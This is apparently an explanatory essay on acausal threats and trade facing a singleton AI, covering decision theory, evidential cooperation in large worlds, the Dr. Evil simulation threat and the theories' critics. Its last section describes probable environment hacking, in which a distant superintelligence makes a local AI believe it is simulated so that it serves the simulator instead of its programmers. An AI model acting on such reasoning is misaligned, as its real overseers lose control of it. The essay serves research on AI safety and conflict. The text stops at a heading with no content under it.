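# Acausal threats and trade as a source of conflict for an AI without rivals

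## What conflict could mean for an AI without rivals

Some AI safety researchers study how advanced AI systems, or the states and companies that run them, might come to threaten, extort or fight one another, and what the systems' designers could do about it in advance. Most of this work assumes a world with several powerful AIs, but there may turn out to be only one. If a single AI gains control of its world and nobody remains who could oppose it, conflict between AIs would no longer seem possible.

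Several writers disagree and argue that even such an AI would have to reckon with agents it could reason about but never see or speak to. These include beings that might be running its whole world as a simulation, AIs too far away for any signal to cross the distance, and minds elsewhere that make decisions the way it does. Such dealings are called *acausal*. They depend on what each agent can work out about the other's choices, and nothing physical passes between them.

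Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, set out a research programme on AI conflict for the Center on Long-Term Risk. Clifton conceded that a world with one dominant actor looks safer from conflict, at least once that actor has achieved dominance, but doubted that the matter was quite so simple. This doubt came from international relations, where scholars have long argued over which distributions of power among states are safest, and it concerns worlds with rivals. Under the foundations of rational agency, the agenda also lists decisions that take account of non-causal dependencies between an agent's actions and their outcomes, which are relevant even to an AI without rivals.

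### One AI in charge

An AI without rivals is a kind of *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses the term for any world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that no other entity could endanger or thwart could all fit the description. This section is only about the machine, a single AI that acts as one agent and has no rival able to oppose it within its reach.

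Many other agents may live under a singleton and pursue their own goals. The definition rules out a causal rival, an agent strong enough to obstruct the singleton that can physically affect it or be affected by it. For Bostrom, even a government that ruled the whole Earth would fail the definition if aliens, or space colonies it did not control, were close enough to interact with it.

An AI with no rivals within reach can still be one of many in the universe. Bostrom points out that many singletons could exist at once if they were too far apart for causal contact. What is within reach can also change over time, because a civilization too distant to matter today may be expanding and may eventually arrive.

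Simulators fit the definition less neatly. Someone running the AI's world on a computer could presumably switch the AI off, so it would lack the first of Bostrom's two powers and would not strictly be a singleton. But it might have no way of finding this out, since everything it could observe might look the same as it would to a real singleton.

### When two agents are in conflict

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, ask when research on conflict between AGIs (artificial general intelligences) would achieve something that other safety work would not. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of the same series, Clifton defines costly conflict as inefficiency after the fact, meaning that there is another outcome that every agent involved prefers to the one they got.

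War is the standard example. Suppose two countries want a territory worth 100 to each of them. The stronger would win a war 60% of the time, and each side would lose 20 from the fighting, whoever won. War is then worth 40 to the stronger country and 20 to the weaker. If they drew lots at the same odds instead, the draw would be worth 60 to the stronger and 40 to the weaker, so each would be better off by the 20 it would have lost in a war.

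Clifton, building on work by the political scientist James Fearon, gives three reasons why clever agents might fight. One side may not know how strong or determined the other is, and may gamble that the other will give in. Both sides may want peace but have no way to bind themselves to it. Or each may commit to a demand before learning what the other has committed to, and the demands may be incompatible. Very capable AIs might solve the first two problems by letting each other inspect copies of themselves, or by building a joint successor to carry out a treaty. Clifton does not think this would rule out incompatible commitments, because agents will sometimes have to commit while unsure what others have done.

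Some conflict is not costly in this sense. A purely spiteful agent, one that acts to minimise whatever another agent values, may prefer fighting to any settlement, in which case there is no outcome that both agents would prefer to the fight. Clifton considers such extreme spite unlikely, though milder spite would still make other conflicts harder to settle.

The definition requires agents with preferences and an outcome that depends on what all of them do, but it doesn't require the agents to meet.

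### When another agent's choice mirrors one's own

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle about how an outcome could depend jointly on agents who never interact. Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and named it after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb, and philosophers have argued over it ever since. An agent may take an opaque box alone, or take both the opaque box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty if it did not. In the version used in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

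| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best expected effects. The prediction has already been made, so the agent's choice cannot change it. Let *q* be the agent's degree of belief that the opaque box is full. Taking only the opaque box has an expected value of *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes has one of *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is, so the agent takes both. The predictor will usually have predicted this and left the opaque box empty, so the agent will usually get only $1,000.

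Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about how things are, weighing each outcome by its probability *given* the act. If the agent takes one box, the million is 99% likely to be there, so the choice is worth $990,000. If it takes both, the choice is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. The agent therefore takes one box, and with these prizes it would do the same for any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

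Logical decision theories are a newer family that includes updateless decision theory and the functional decision theory (FDT) that Yudkowsky and Soares defend. According to the Alignment Forum's page on *Newcomb's Problem*, their common principle is to decide as though choosing the logical output of one's own decision algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one adds 6288 and 1048 and displays 7336, the other will display 7336 for the same sum, with no signal needed between them. A reliable predictor contains an accurate model of how the agent decides, so on this view the agent's algorithm in effect runs in two places, and the agent should choose the output that would be best in both, which is to take one box.

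Now replace the predictor with an exact copy of the agent. The two sit in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and must each cooperate or defect. Yudkowsky and Soares use these payoffs, with the agent's own listed first:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 / $1,000,000 | $0 / $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 / $0 | $1,000 / $1,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the agent's own payoffs match those in the Newcomb table. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two are the same problem. A CDT agent defects, because defecting earns an extra $1,000 whatever the copy does. The copy reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates, because cooperating is strong evidence that the copy cooperates too. Two exact copies will almost certainly make the same choice, so the agent compares $1,000,000 for cooperating with $1,000 for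 defecting. An FDT agent also cooperates, but its reason is that the same reasoning is taking place in both rooms, and both agents do better if it leads to cooperation.

A different kind of case separates EDT from the logical theories. Suppose that smoking is harmless, and that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. On the standard version of EDT, an agent who would enjoy smoking abstains, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. The FDT agent smokes, as the CDT agent does. To the FDT agent, the correlation is merely statistical and gives no reason to abstain, because a lesion does not model anyone's reasoning. In dealings with distant strangers, an EDT agent can likewise treat any correlation between its choice and a stranger's as a reason, whereas an FDT agent needs the stranger to be running its decision procedure, or something close to it, or at least to be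 modelling it.

Causal decision theorists know that agents who follow their theory tend to leave Newcomb's problem with less money than agents who take one box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives their usual reply, that the problem rewards irrationality. On this view, a sensible person might prepare by becoming disposed to take one box, but taking one box would still be the wrong act once the money was in place. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly observe that an agent following causal decision theory would readily bind itself to one box if offered the chance before the prediction. Philosophers have not settled which decision theory is right.

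The logic of the copy case holds at any distance. Leslie (1991) describes an exact double in another half of the universe. If Leslie throws a stone, the double throws one too, so Leslie can kill a bird there by throwing a stone in the right way here. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and holds that, although it is not real causation, it guarantees results just as well.

### Not knowing which one you are

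Copies create another difficulty, because an agent with a copy may not know which of the two it is. Philosophers call beliefs about one's own place in the world self-locating. *Self-Locating Beliefs* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) illustrates them with Lewis's story of two gods. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each knows every fact about their world but doesn't know which god he is, so no further fact about the world would help.

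Self-locating uncertainty is not knowing which of several indistinguishable situations one is in, or which of several copies one is. In the philosopher Adam Elga's paper *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Dr. Evil learns that somebody has made a duplicate of him. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should be equally confident that he is the duplicate and that he is the original. If there were a thousand duplicates, the same reasoning would give him a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the original. An AI that suspects someone of running copies of it is in a similar position. It may be in base reality, the physical world that is not itself a simulation, or it may be one of the copies, and it cannot tell which by observing its surroundings.

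### Threats, trades and the baseline

An outside agent that wanted something from the singleton might threaten it or offer it a trade. In both cases, the agent undertakes to bring about a certain consequence if and only if the singleton acts in a certain way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion, threats and offers differ in how that consequence compares with a baseline, the situation the recipient would otherwise have been in. A robber who proposes to hurt a passer-by if she keeps her valuables is making a threat, because people who keep their valuables do not normally get hurt. A salesman who proposes to withhold a holiday from a customer who does not pay is making an offer, because people do not normally get free holidays.

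*Extortion and trade negotiations*, an Alignment Forum post, models the idea as a small game, illustrated here with made-up numbers. If the issuer leaves the target alone, both score 0. If the issuer makes a threat and the target concedes, the issuer gains 5 and the target loses 5. If the target resists and the issuer carries out the threat, the issuer loses 1 and the target loses 10. This is extortion because a target that resists ends up below the 0 it would have scored if left alone. In a negotiation over a sale, the worst either side can do is walk away, which leaves the other where it began.

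With the same numbers, a threat that the issuer carries out is costly conflict by Clifton's definition, because both parties would have preferred 0 and 0. If the target gives in instead, there is no costly conflict, because the issuer likes the result. A singleton that gave in to every demand would therefore have no costly conflicts, but it might be very badly off.

The hard part of telling a threat from an offer is finding the baseline. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip one beating in return for some service. This is an offer if the baseline is what the slave can predict, but a threat if the baseline is how anyone ought to treat another person. *Extortion and trade negotiations* gives a case with no wrongdoer. Two people, one with water and one with food, will both die unless they trade, and it is unclear whether "both die" can be the baseline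 when neither would ever let it happen. An observer also cannot simply infer the baseline from the target's options, because, as *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* points out, being left alone is no longer one of them once the blackmailer has acted.

Agents that never meet have no customs or past dealings from which to take a baseline, so the natural candidate is what the target would have had if the other agent had never taken it into account. As a rough test, the target faces a threat if it would do better by being known never to respond to such proposals, and a trade if it would do better by being known to respond. In Nozick's account of coercion, the coercer has to communicate a claim that the victim finds credible, but an acausal threat comes with no message, so the target has to work out for itself that the threat exists.

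### Four channels

*The Hour I First Believed*, an April Fools' Day essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes superintelligences that each have complete control of a universe and still trade with one another. The essay and the thought experiments above suggest four channels through which an outside agent could matter to a singleton. First, an agent elsewhere may simulate copies of the singleton and reward or punish them, so a singleton that might be one of the copies has a reason to care what that agent wants. Second, distant agents may make decisions in the same way as the singleton, so that its choice is evidence of theirs or, on the logical theories, settles both at once. Third, the singleton and a distant agent may model each other well enough to bargain or make threats solely through their predictions of each other. Fourth, a civilization that is now out of reach may one day meet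 the singleton in space and become a causal rival, with each side bringing any commitments it made before they met.

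## Cooperation with similar agents in a large universe

A singleton might gain something from agents it will never meet. Suppose that other AIs or civilizations, far beyond its reach, make decisions much as it does but want different things. If the singleton does something they value, its choice is evidence that they, reasoning along the same lines, do something it values. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL) is the idea that such agents should help one another for this reason, even though none of them will ever find out whether the others did. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) introduced it as "multiverse-wide superrationality", where a multiverse is any universe large enough to hold many agents who cannot interact.

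### From a donation game to the universe

Oesterheld begins with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people get the same letter, and each must reply with C or D without talking to the others. Sending C adds $2 to every other player's balance, while sending D adds $5 to the sender's own. The letter says that the organiser picked the players because they think alike about such puzzles. Each player cares only about her own balance, and sending D leaves her $5 better off than sending C, whatever the others send. But everyone gets $38 if they all send C, and only $5 if they all send D.

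Hofstadter's answer was C, because a line of reasoning that leads one player to choose C will lead the others to choose it too. He called this kind of cooperation superrationality. The players need not be exact copies for it to work. Let *p* be the probability that any given other player sends a C if the agent sends a C, and *q* the probability that the other player sends a C if the agent sends a D. An EDT agent expects $38 × *p* from sending a C and $38 × *q* + $5 from sending a D, so it sends a C whenever *p* − *q* is more than 5/38, or about 0.13. A CDT agent sends a D whatever the values of *p* and *q*.

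To extend the argument from twenty players to the universe, Oesterheld needs a great many agents. Nguyen and Aldred note in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* that the universe is probably much larger than the part we can observe and may be infinite. In a universe that large, some agents should think about problems like this one in much the same way as the singleton, so their choices will correlate with its own.

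These agents must also want different things, or they would have nothing to trade. Oesterheld imagines an agent that cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. It can do 1 more unit of good by its own values, or it can create a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who value such things. Far away, another agent cares about art and interestingness. Its world has plenty of both, but also wars, loneliness and blood sports that it could stop while giving up little of what it values. Each agent would get much more of what it wants if both helped each other. A singleton could easily be in this position, since an AI that controls a whole region of space may already have most of what it wants there.

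This kind of cooperation doesn't work for an agent that cares only about its own surroundings, because nothing a distant agent did could matter to it. Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* requires more than some concern for distant places. Its argument is meant for agents who would let their effects on places no signal from here will reach dominate their decisions, if those effects could be large enough.

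An agent need not get help from the same agents it helps. In Oesterheld's *Invitation to comment on a draft*, agent X may have reason to help agent Y even if X is certain that Y can do nothing for it, because X's choice is evidence of how other agents who face a similar decision, and who could help X, will choose. No one has to check that help was given, just as a player facing her own copy does not need to see the copy's move.

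### How much correlation is enough

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gives an example with two agents, Alice and Bob, who live in separate universes. Alice has 10 units of some resource and Bob has 5. Alice's utility is the total number of units the two spend on her goals. Bob has diminishing returns within each universe, where *x* units spent on his goals are worth √(2*x*) to him. If each spends everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. If Alice spends 1.85 units on Bob's goals and Bob spends 3.15 on hers, Alice gets 11.30 and Bob gets 3.85.

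An EDT agent in Alice's place would give up 1.85 units of utility for certain by helping Bob, but would then think Bob more likely to give her help worth 3.15. Let *p* and *q* now stand for the probability that Bob helps if she does and if she does not. She should help only if 3.15 × (*p* − *q*) is more than 1.85, so *p* − *q* must be above 0.59. Bob would give up 1.24 in the hope of gaining 1.92, so his threshold is 0.64. For two agents, *p* − *q* must be greater than the utility an agent gives up by helping divided by the utility it gains from being helped.

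That is a high correlation for two strangers, but smaller deals require less. If Alice gave 0.05 units and Bob gave 0.2, a difference of just over 0.25 would be enough for both. In Oesterheld's example, where each agent gives up 1 so that the other gains 100, any difference above 0.01 would be enough.

Oesterheld also argues that the number of agents makes up for weak correlations. Suppose that 99.99% of agents do not correlate with us, and that our helping raises the probability that each of the others helps by only one percentage point. If there are a billion others, we can expect ten million more helpers. The calculation is correct, but it omits a loss that also grows with the number of agents. Our choice is evidence about what agents who share our values will do, and each one that helps an agent with different values devotes fewer resources to our shared goals.

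Another of Treutlein's examples illustrates this. There are two equally common types of agent with different values, and an agent never knows which type any other agent belongs to. Each can do something worth 3 to its own type and nothing to the other, or something worth 2 to both. Agents of the same type always choose alike. With ten other agents, the selfish act has an expected utility of 18 + 10*q* and the generous act 12 + 10*p*, where *p* is now the probability that the other type is generous if the agent's own type is, and *q* the probability that it is generous if the agent's own type is selfish. The generous act is therefore better only if *p* − *q* is above 0.6. With only one other agent, it is never better. As the number of others grows, the threshold falls towards 0.5 but stays above it, because each agent of one's own type that switches to the generous act reduces utility by 1,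 while each agent of the other type that switches adds 2.

Large numbers of agents make what happens in one's own universe negligible, but they do not guarantee that a weak correlation is enough to make helping worthwhile. Suppose an agent's choice to help raises the chance of helping by *s* for each agent who shares its values and by *d* for each agent who does not. If both kinds are very numerous and equally common, helping is worthwhile when *d*/*s* is greater than the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain. Oesterheld's calculation assumes that all superrational agents correlate perfectly, which makes *d* equal to *s*. Helping is then worthwhile whenever it does more good for others than the same effort would do for oneself, and an agent should give its own values no priority.

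Correlations could also be negative, so that helping would be evidence that others do not help. Oesterheld thinks this unlikely, since an agent would have to work out what similar agents do and then do the opposite. Negative correlation is also mathematically limited. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C act alike, so three or more agents cannot all be opposed to one another. For choices between two options, an average agent's covariances with all the others cannot add up to less than −1/4, however many agents there are. With a billion agents, they could add up to about +250 million.

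Knowledge can destroy the correlation between agents' choices, which is a more awkward problem for a very capable AI. Oesterheld describes a player in the donation game who is about to post her C when the postal worker tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will send a D. The postal worker is almost never wrong, so the player can no longer learn anything about the others' choices from her own, and she may as well send a D. The other players hear similar forecasts and do the same, which is why the forecasts come true. Oesterheld's remedy is to commit to cooperating before the forecast arrives, or to be an agent that always acts as it would have committed itself to act. A singleton good enough at predicting distant agents would be in the same position, and would have to settle its policy before it learned too much about them.

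### Choosing a compromise

Alice and Bob could have split their resources in many other ways that left both better off. Since they cannot talk, each has to work out alone which split the other has in mind. Treutlein treats this as a bargaining problem with incomplete information. Each agent has a *type*, which consists of its values and its opportunities to promote its own and others' values. It knows its own type but has only probabilities for the types of the rest. With *n* agents, the expected utility of an agent of type *t* is

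EU(*t*) = *u*(*t* → *t*) + (*n* − 1) × Σ P(*t′* | *t*) × *u*(*t′* → *t*)

where *u*(*t′* → *t*) is the utility that an agent of type *t′* produces for one of type *t*, and the sum runs over all types. When *n* is large, the first term hardly matters. The formula assumes that good done in different universes simply adds up, which rules out agents who care about, say, average happiness across the universe. Treutlein also assumes a finite number of agents, although an infinite universe is the likeliest kind to be large enough for ECL.

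The agents in the model don't bargain. Treutlein uses bargaining theory because they still need to decide which compromise to pursue, and a well-motivated answer may be a Schelling point, a solution that people who cannot communicate settle on because it stands out.

A good compromise should at least be Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Treutlein proves that when the agents' options vary smoothly, this requires all of them to maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities. To see why, suppose Alice and Bob use different weights. Alice stops where giving up 1 more unit of her utility would produce 2 for Bob, and Bob stops where giving up 1 more unit of his would produce 1 for her. If Alice now gives up 1 more unit, Bob gains 2, and if Bob gives up 1.5 units in his universe, Alice gains 1.5. Both end up 0.5 ahead, so the original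 outcome was not Pareto optimal.

Oesterheld had reached much the same view less formally, and had considered setting the weights by first putting everyone's utilities on a common scale. One way to do this is to give them all the same variance. Treutlein objects that this can leave an agent worse off than with no compromise, and gives a case where it moves two agents from utilities of 0 and 0 to −1 and 3. The case is extreme, because the losing agent already had its best available outcome and no trade could have helped it, but an agent that can foresee such a loss still has no reason to join the compromise.

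Treutlein prefers to pick the outcome directly, and suggests the *Nash bargaining solution*, the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would have had without a deal. The split between Alice and Bob was the Nash solution to their problem. Economists have derived it from a few plausible axioms, for example that rescaling someone's utilities should make no difference, and several models of real bargaining also lead to it. It is also simple, so agents elsewhere might well arrive at it. Treutlein adds that Google Scholar searches return more than ten times as many papers for it as for its main rival, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. That comparison covers only human research, and Treutlein admits that John Nash's fame may partly explain the difference.

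Treutlein considers whether rational agents could expect one another to carry out such a compromise. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, each agent does the best it can while taking what the others do as fixed, which here just means that everyone pursues their own values. Treutlein instead uses *dependency equilibria*, a concept introduced by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. A dependency equilibrium is a set of probabilities for what all the agents do together, such that any act an agent might perform has the highest expected utility *given* that the agent performs it. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma can be a dependency equilibrium.

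Treutlein proves that the Nash bargaining solution is a dependency equilibrium if the agents would otherwise each pursue their own values. In the proof, each agent believes that if it departed from this compromise, the others would turn out to be pursuing their own values too. The same proof also applies to every outcome that is at least as good for everyone as no cooperation. It shows that some coherent set of beliefs would support the compromise, but not that anyone has reason to hold them. Treutlein acknowledges that the concept of dependency equilibrium does little to narrow down these beliefs.

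Groups of agents may also prefer a deal that includes fewer parties. In one of Treutlein's examples, two agents can do a lot for a third who can do little for them. The Nash solution gives these two 4.33 each and the third 5.67, but the two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. This is in tension with Oesterheld's claim that one should help even those who cannot help anybody in return. If most agents reason as these two do, a singleton with little to offer may be left out.

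### How the gains shrink with doubt

The more an agent doubts that agents with other values exist, or that they decide as it does, the less it gains from ECL. In Treutlein's model, either doubt lowers the weight the agent gives to the other type. Treutlein works through cases in which two types are equally common overall, but each believes that agents elsewhere are more likely to be of its own type. The table shows how much each agent gains under the Nash solution, compared with pursuing only its own values. The figures come from Treutlein's formulas, first for utility that grows with the square root of resources and then for utility that grows with their logarithm, given a billion units to spend.

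| Probability that another agent is of the other type | Gain, square root | Gain, logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

In the square-root case, doubt about finding other agents who could help reduces the gains from trade in two ways. An agent expects to find fewer such agents, and each of them gives less because it has the same doubt about getting help in return. With logarithmic utility, doubt reduces the gains less, because an agent with plenty of resources loses very little by giving away a large share of them. An AI in control of a galaxy might have either kind of values, or it might value every extra star as much as the last. If all the agents had values of this last kind and were equally good at promoting each other's goals, they would gain nothing from trading.

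These numbers also depend on the assumption that all agents start from the same prior probabilities over types. This is a strong assumption about minds that evolved or were built in different parts of the universe, and Treutlein does not know how far ECL breaks down without it.

### Do agents who think alike want the same things?

The most serious objection to ECL concerns the ratio *d*/*s*. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) sketches a model of decision-making in which agents correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, an agent that helps those with different values mostly gets evidence that agents who share its own values are giving their resources away. DiGiovanni directs the objection at humans and early AIs, but thinks it probably holds for advanced superintelligences too.

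In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), Buhler makes a similar argument, though Buhler now thinks DiGiovanni makes it better. Buhler accepts ECL in theory, but argues that two agents' decisions are linked only if the agents have compatible decision theories, process information in similar ways and have seen similar evidence. Animals that look and behave exactly alike usually do so because they share an ancestor, and only rarely because unrelated species evolved the same traits. Buhler thinks that linked decisions will also mostly come from a shared origin, such as common genes or experiences, which tends to produce shared values. For example, a person's decisions after lunch are far more likely to be linked to her own decisions before lunch than to those of a superrational stranger in another part of the universe.

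Oesterheld had anticipated a simpler version of this worry, that we correlate only with near-copies of ourselves. He replied that decision theories are compatible with very many kinds of mind, since an agent can follow EDT whatever it values. Buhler answers that following the same theory is not enough. In *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a list of common objections with replies, Nguyen and Aldred defend ECL against the charge that it is too weird to be true by saying that it combines two ideas that are quite plausible separately. But one can accept both ideas and still doubt that strangers correlate with us enough to matter.

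A more promising reply from some defenders is that the choice that has to correlate can be very abstract. Agents with quite different histories might all consider whether to commit to promoting the combined values of everyone they cooperate with in this way. If that option is natural to think of, and the agents are in roughly similar positions when they consider it, their choices could correlate even though their moods and most of their other decisions do not. We have only one example of a technological civilization, so it is hard to tell whether the option is that natural.

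The dispute is partly about degree. Finnveden concludes that ECL should make people care less about whose values win out in the universe, by an amount that depends on the ratio of evidence *d* to *s*. If *d* is a tenth of *s*, and strangers and allies are equally common, an agent should still help whenever the benefit is more than ten times the loss. The trade between Oesterheld's suffering-reducer and art lover has a loss-to-benefit ratio of 1 to 100, so *d* would have to be less than a hundredth of *s* to rule out trades like it. Nobody knows how to estimate the ratio of *d* to *s*, and DiGiovanni's argument may well be strong enough to push it that low for humans.

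The objection looks somewhat weaker for a singleton. Buhler relies heavily on how easily a mood or a chance remark changes a human's decisions, and an AI that had thought the matter through would presumably be more stable. It might also be able to work out what distant agents value. Buhler considers this hopeless for humans, and without it even a well-meant attempt to help those agents could do them no good. But AIs from different civilizations would have no common origin, so any correlation between them would have to come from arriving at the same reasoning independently.

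Interest in ECL has cooled somewhat. CLR's *Overview* says ECL is not currently one of the centre's research priorities. DiGiovanni still thinks the objection "basically holds up", but that other topics matter more.

### What a singleton could gain or lose

If the premises of ECL hold, a singleton can use some of the resources it hardly needs to advance other agents' goals, and expect more of its own goals to be achieved in places it cannot reach. This reasoning applies only if the singleton follows EDT or something like it, although some philosophers argue that even a small credence in EDT should be enough, given how much would be at stake. If the singleton declines to cooperate, nobody retaliates, and it keeps everything it controls.

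The main risk of this cooperation is that it fails. If Alice spends 1.85 units on Bob and Bob spends nothing on her, she is left with 8.15 units instead of the 10 she could have had. The same can happen when both mean well but have different compromises in mind. Clifton's definition of costly conflict also covers the case in which nobody helps, since every agent would have preferred that everybody did. It seems strange to call that conflict, because no one has tried to harm anyone and each agent has what it would have had if it had never thought about the others. A singleton that helps in vain loses no more than it chose to give.

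A singleton could lose more if other agents cooperated without it. In Treutlein's model, three agents who each pursue their own goals get payoffs of 5, 5 and 15, because the third also benefits from what the first two do for themselves. If the first two switch to a goal they share, they get 8 each and the third drops to 5. A singleton could suffer such a loss whether or not it believed in ECL. But the loss would be a side effect of the others' cooperation, and nobody would impose it to get something from the singleton.

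ECL also gives a singleton that cares about distant places a reason to want the agents there to get on well with one another. Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* lists ways to make AIs' dealings with distant civilizations go better, such as avoiding spiteful values or keeping an AI from making rash early commitments. Because ECL makes us care more about those civilizations, it raises the value of all such work, even if no one is threatening us.

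It is less clear whether ECL itself could expose a singleton to threats. A remark posted with *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* suggests that commitment races, in which each side tries to bind itself before the other does, make little sense when one thinks only about ECL. Treutlein expects coercion to matter less in ECL than in ordinary bargaining because nobody makes an explicit threat. But bargaining theory allows agents to strengthen their position by choosing what they would do without a deal. Treutlein gives an example in which this leads to an outcome that is also a dependency equilibrium, but where one agent gets 2.5 instead of the 3 it would have had if both had simply pursued their own goals.

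Treutlein also sees no principled line between ECL and acausal trade, in which agents simulate one another to reach an agreement. To infer something about a distant agent from its own choice, the singleton has to ask how an agent similar to itself would respond, while that agent asks the same about the singleton. If either agent commits to responding in a certain way, this could change what each of them concludes. A singleton is safe from pressure through such commitments only as long as the agents it cooperates with do not work out how it would respond to them.

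## A distant AI that simulates copies of its target

A distant agent could put more direct pressure on a singleton than ECL does, by making it doubt whether it is a singleton. Elga's paper on Dr. Evil describes such a threat. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable battlestation on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force has built a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation. The duplicate's experiences match his at every moment, so both are now reading the message. The Force will treat the duplicate well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him otherwise. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false messages.

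Nobody can harm Dr. Evil in his battlestation, and he does not care what happens to duplicates. But once he has read the message, he cannot be sure that he isn't the duplicate, who will be tortured if he refuses to surrender. His memories of a long evil career can't rule this out, because the duplicate has the same ones. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should surrender.

### How sure can Dr. Evil be that he is the original?

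Elga thinks Dr. Evil should divide his confidence equally between being the original and being the duplicate. This follows from an *indifference principle* that covers all people in the same world whose states are indistinguishable. Because the principle applies only within a single world, Dr. Evil can still think it very unlikely that he is in a world nothing like the one he seems to be in, such as one where he is a lone brain in a vat.

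In the argument for an even split, researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. They wake only Al on heads and only the duplicate on tails. Elga holds that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should still give heads a credence of 10%. Let *a* be the credence Al would have in being Al if both had woken. By the rule just given, learning that only one had woken would change his credence in heads to 0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)), which equals 10% only if *a* is one half.

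Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) object in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* that the argument is circular. If *a* is 90%, the same formula gives heads a credence of 50%. This makes sense because someone who is fairly sure he is Al should take his waking as evidence of heads. Only someone who already accepts the even split would think that waking is no evidence about the coin. Elga replied by email that the claim about the coin could be a premise in its own right. Azhar and colleagues don't find that premise independently appealing, but they consider an even split a reasonable default and agree that Dr. Evil ought to surrender.

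Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, doubts that ignorance can justify an exact probability. A roulette player has good reason to give each slot the same probability, but Al simply doesn't know who he is, so his credence might better be a range, such as 0.2 to 0.8. Weatherson also shows that the principle breaks down if there are infinitely many duplicates. Each would have to give zero credence to being any particular duplicate, yet be certain of being one of them. This violates a standard axiom of probability, which matters here because the universe may well be infinite.

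Adlam (2024) raises a more radical objection in *Against Self-Location*. If Dr. Evil and the duplicate both bet on who they are, they will make the same bet, and the best bet depends on whose winnings matter. Adlam concludes that credences about who one is merely encode how much an agent cares about each of the people it might be, and that rationality does not require it to care about them equally. On this view, Dr. Evil could refuse without reasoning incorrectly if he cared only about what the original achieves.

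### Probable environment hacking

Dr. Evil learns of the threat from a message, but a singleton would have to infer it. In 2016 Yudkowsky described how this might happen in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, an entry on Arbital, a website of technical explainers. He credits Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, with recognising the security problem, and Rolf Nelson with an earlier, less general version in which a friendly AI does the simulating.

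In *probable environment hacking*, a distant superintelligence runs a great many AIs that a local AI cannot tell apart from itself. The most likely explanation of the local AI's inputs is then that it is in one of these simulations, where the distant superintelligence decides what is true. For example, engineers might build an AI to do what its programmers really want, and the AI might identify its programmers as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. If it comes to believe that a simulator is the most likely cause, it may start to serve the simulator. The AI would be mistaken about whom it works for, not giving in to extortion. But a simulator could also exploit the AI's doubt about whether it is in a simulation, as the Philosophy Defense Force does, and punish copies that disobey.

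Yudkowsky expects the attack to work by default under three conditions. The local AI must reason about what causes its inputs, treating itself as part of a physical world. It must expect distant superintelligences to follow logical decision theories and to care what happens in the region the local AI will control. And a change in its beliefs about its environment must be able to redirect its preferences.

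The second condition depends on the distant superintelligence's decision theory because the simulations have no effect on the local AI, which will never observe whether anyone is running them. A distant superintelligence that followed CDT would therefore see no reason to use resources on them. One that followed a logical decision theory could regard its choice and the local AI's prediction of that choice as results of the same reasoning, so it might run the simulations in order to be an agent that the local AI predicts will run them.

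The immediate harm therefore comes from the local AI's own model of the distant one, because only its prediction that the copies exist changes its behaviour. An AI that never thought about distant superintelligences would be immune, which is why Arbital advises designers to keep most AIs from doing so. The distant superintelligence would gain even more if the local AI believed in copies that were never run. A commenter on the entry replies that an AI with a good enough model would recognise that the copies did not exist, so the superintelligence would have to run them. A local AI with a poor model, however, might obey a simulator that does not exist.

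### When it pays to comply

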